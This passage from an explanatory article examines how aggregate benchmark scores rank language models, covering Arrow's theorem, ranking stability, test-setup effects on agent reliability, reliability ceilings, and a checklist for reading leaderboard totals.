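Averaging each model's ranks avoids such cycles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. On the world history questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added a weaker model, Llama 2. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it moved only Claude 3 Opus down a place for speed. GPT-3.5 then ranked above Claude 3 Opus overall, although neither model's results had changed.

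The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule can avoid every problem of this kind. With at least three models and two tests, no way of combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.
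- No single test always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. An arithmetic mean of scores can meet the last four conditions because it also uses the size of the differences, but it depends on the assumption that points on different tests are worth the same.

Gordienko and colleagues reply that the theorem's first condition is too strong, since real measures don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Suppose the models can be ordered, for example from smallest to largest, so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. The smallest model may rank highest on speed, and a large one on accuracy. With an odd number of measures, majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking. Close agreement between measures can also be enough to give one.

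In tests of many combinations of models and measures on MMLU, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of nearly 200,000 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The high figure partly reflects the choice of measures, because four of the six were slightly different ways of counting correct answers. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, the share fell to 80.84%. On a separate collection of 80 datasets, only half gave a consistent ranking.

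When there is no consistent ranking, a recommended first step is to check whether any model still beats all the others. If none does, a leaderboard can list the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it, and users can choose from that group according to their priorities. This seems better than forcing a complete order onto results that don't support one.

### How stable rankings are

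Even a consistent ranking may depend on a few favourable results. Oh (2026), in *Position*, applied three checks to pairs of top models on public leaderboards. A lead failed a check if it was small relative to how much the gap varied between tasks, if the leader won no more than 60% of tasks, or if removing at most a fifth of the tasks could reverse the order. At least one check failed for 39% of the pairs on MMLU and 44% on LiveBench, another language-model benchmark.

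The last check is harsh because it allows removing the tasks that most favour the leader. A leader that fails a check can still be a good choice, since a model can win on fewer tasks but by larger margins. Still, the MMLU failures were most common among the top ten models, where people pay the most attention to small differences.

An agent's ranking also depends on the test setup, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine agent benchmarks. It measured reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation between scores that comes from lasting differences rather than from the particular conditions of the test.

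Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of models together with their setups, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models alone. A leaderboard that reliably identifies the best combination of model and setup can therefore still be a poor guide to which model is best.

More tasks would not solve this. In a simplified form, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark is:

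reliability = *V* / (*V* + *T*/*n* + *S*/*k*)

Here *V* is the variation from lasting differences between models, *T* is the variation from models doing better on some tasks than others, and *S* is the variation from models doing better in some setups than others. *n* is the number of tasks and *k* is the number of setups. Adding tasks shrinks only *T*/*n*. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. For a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

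These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three setups. For the web-browsing benchmark, the agreement between rankings from two setups could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58. The general conclusion is more certain because changing only the setup also greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

### Tasks with several legitimate answers

An average also counts a missing point the same on every task, even when no model could have earned it. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the target answer that the prompt can remove.

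Suppose a benchmark asks for a reply to a customer, and eight replies are equally likely to be the one in the answer key. Identifying it would take three yes-or-no questions. If the prompt rules out six of the replies, one question is left, so the prompt has removed two thirds of the uncertainty and the ceiling is 0.67. Even a perfect model would have to guess between the last two replies, and would match the key only half the time.

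Some of the remaining uncertainty may come from missing information, such as the company's house style, which the user could add to the prompt. The rest may be a matter of taste, which more information would not resolve. Majumdar counts formal proofs and arithmetic as fully verifiable. More test results could make a medical diagnosis fully verifiable, but no additional information could do the same for creative writing.

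A comparison of benchmarks fits this theory. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models had similar scores well below the maximum, whereas the best scores were nearly perfect on mathematics benchmarks where the leaders were that close. But models could also cluster at a low score because they share a weakness or the graders are too strict, so the comparison doesn't prove that the writing benchmarks have reached their ceilings.

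The ceiling also depends on how answers are scored. Many different programs can solve the same problem, and Majumdar treats such tasks as fully verifiable because any program that passes the tests counts as correct. A writing benchmark that accepted any good reply would have a higher ceiling than one that required a particular reply, although readers would still disagree about which replies are good.

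This can considerably change what an average means. If nobody could score more than 60 on the third invented task, model B's 55 would be close to the highest possible score, and its only real weakness would be the fourth task.

### The case for aggregate scores

Despite these problems, an aggregate is often more reliable than any of its parts, because averaging reduces chance errors. If four tests have independent errors and each has a margin of error of 10 points, their simple average has a margin of 5. Averaging over different benchmarks also reduces the effect of advantages that a model has on just one of them. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75.

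Models on an agent leaderboard have often taken different tests with different setups, which a simple average of their scores ignores. When Hardy and colleagues adjusted for these differences, their rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for the simple average, although three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

Aggregates can also track progress for longer than a single benchmark can. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. A benchmark hard enough to separate the models of 2026 would probably have given GPT-4 and its rivals scores near zero, so it could not have shown how long GPT-4 led.

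Aggregate scores predict other results well because a general factor accounts for much of the difference between models. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, since both measures rise over time.

### Reading an aggregate score

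A few checks can prevent most misreadings, and many of them take only minutes.

1. Look up the components and the version. A total without image tests says little about reading charts, and a total from an older version may measure something else.
2. Look at the weights and the averaging rule. Near-duplicate tests may count several times, and a harmonic mean may depend on very few tasks. Chen and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish how much each task contributes.
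3. Find the lowest scores. Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of model designs, shows the Artificial Analysis total next to separate results for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. A low score matters if the task is part of the intended work, but it may also come from a low ceiling or a faulty test.
4. Compare the lead with the uncertainty. If the margins of error overlap heavily, price or speed may be a better reason to choose between two models. It also helps to count how many of the tests the leader won.
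5. Check the test setup. A score from a setup with special tools or a high reasoning setting may not apply to the version that a user can buy.
6. Recalculate the average for the intended use, by multiplying each score by the share of the work it represents.

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose model C scores 50 in knowledge work, 70 in coding, 40 in science and 50 in general ability, while model D scores 55, 50, 70 and 55 in the same areas. With equal weights, D leads by 57.5 to 52.5. For someone whose work is 70% coding and 30% knowledge work, C leads by 64 to 51.5. These weights help only if the tests resemble the work, so C would be the first model to try on real tasks, but it might not do better on them.
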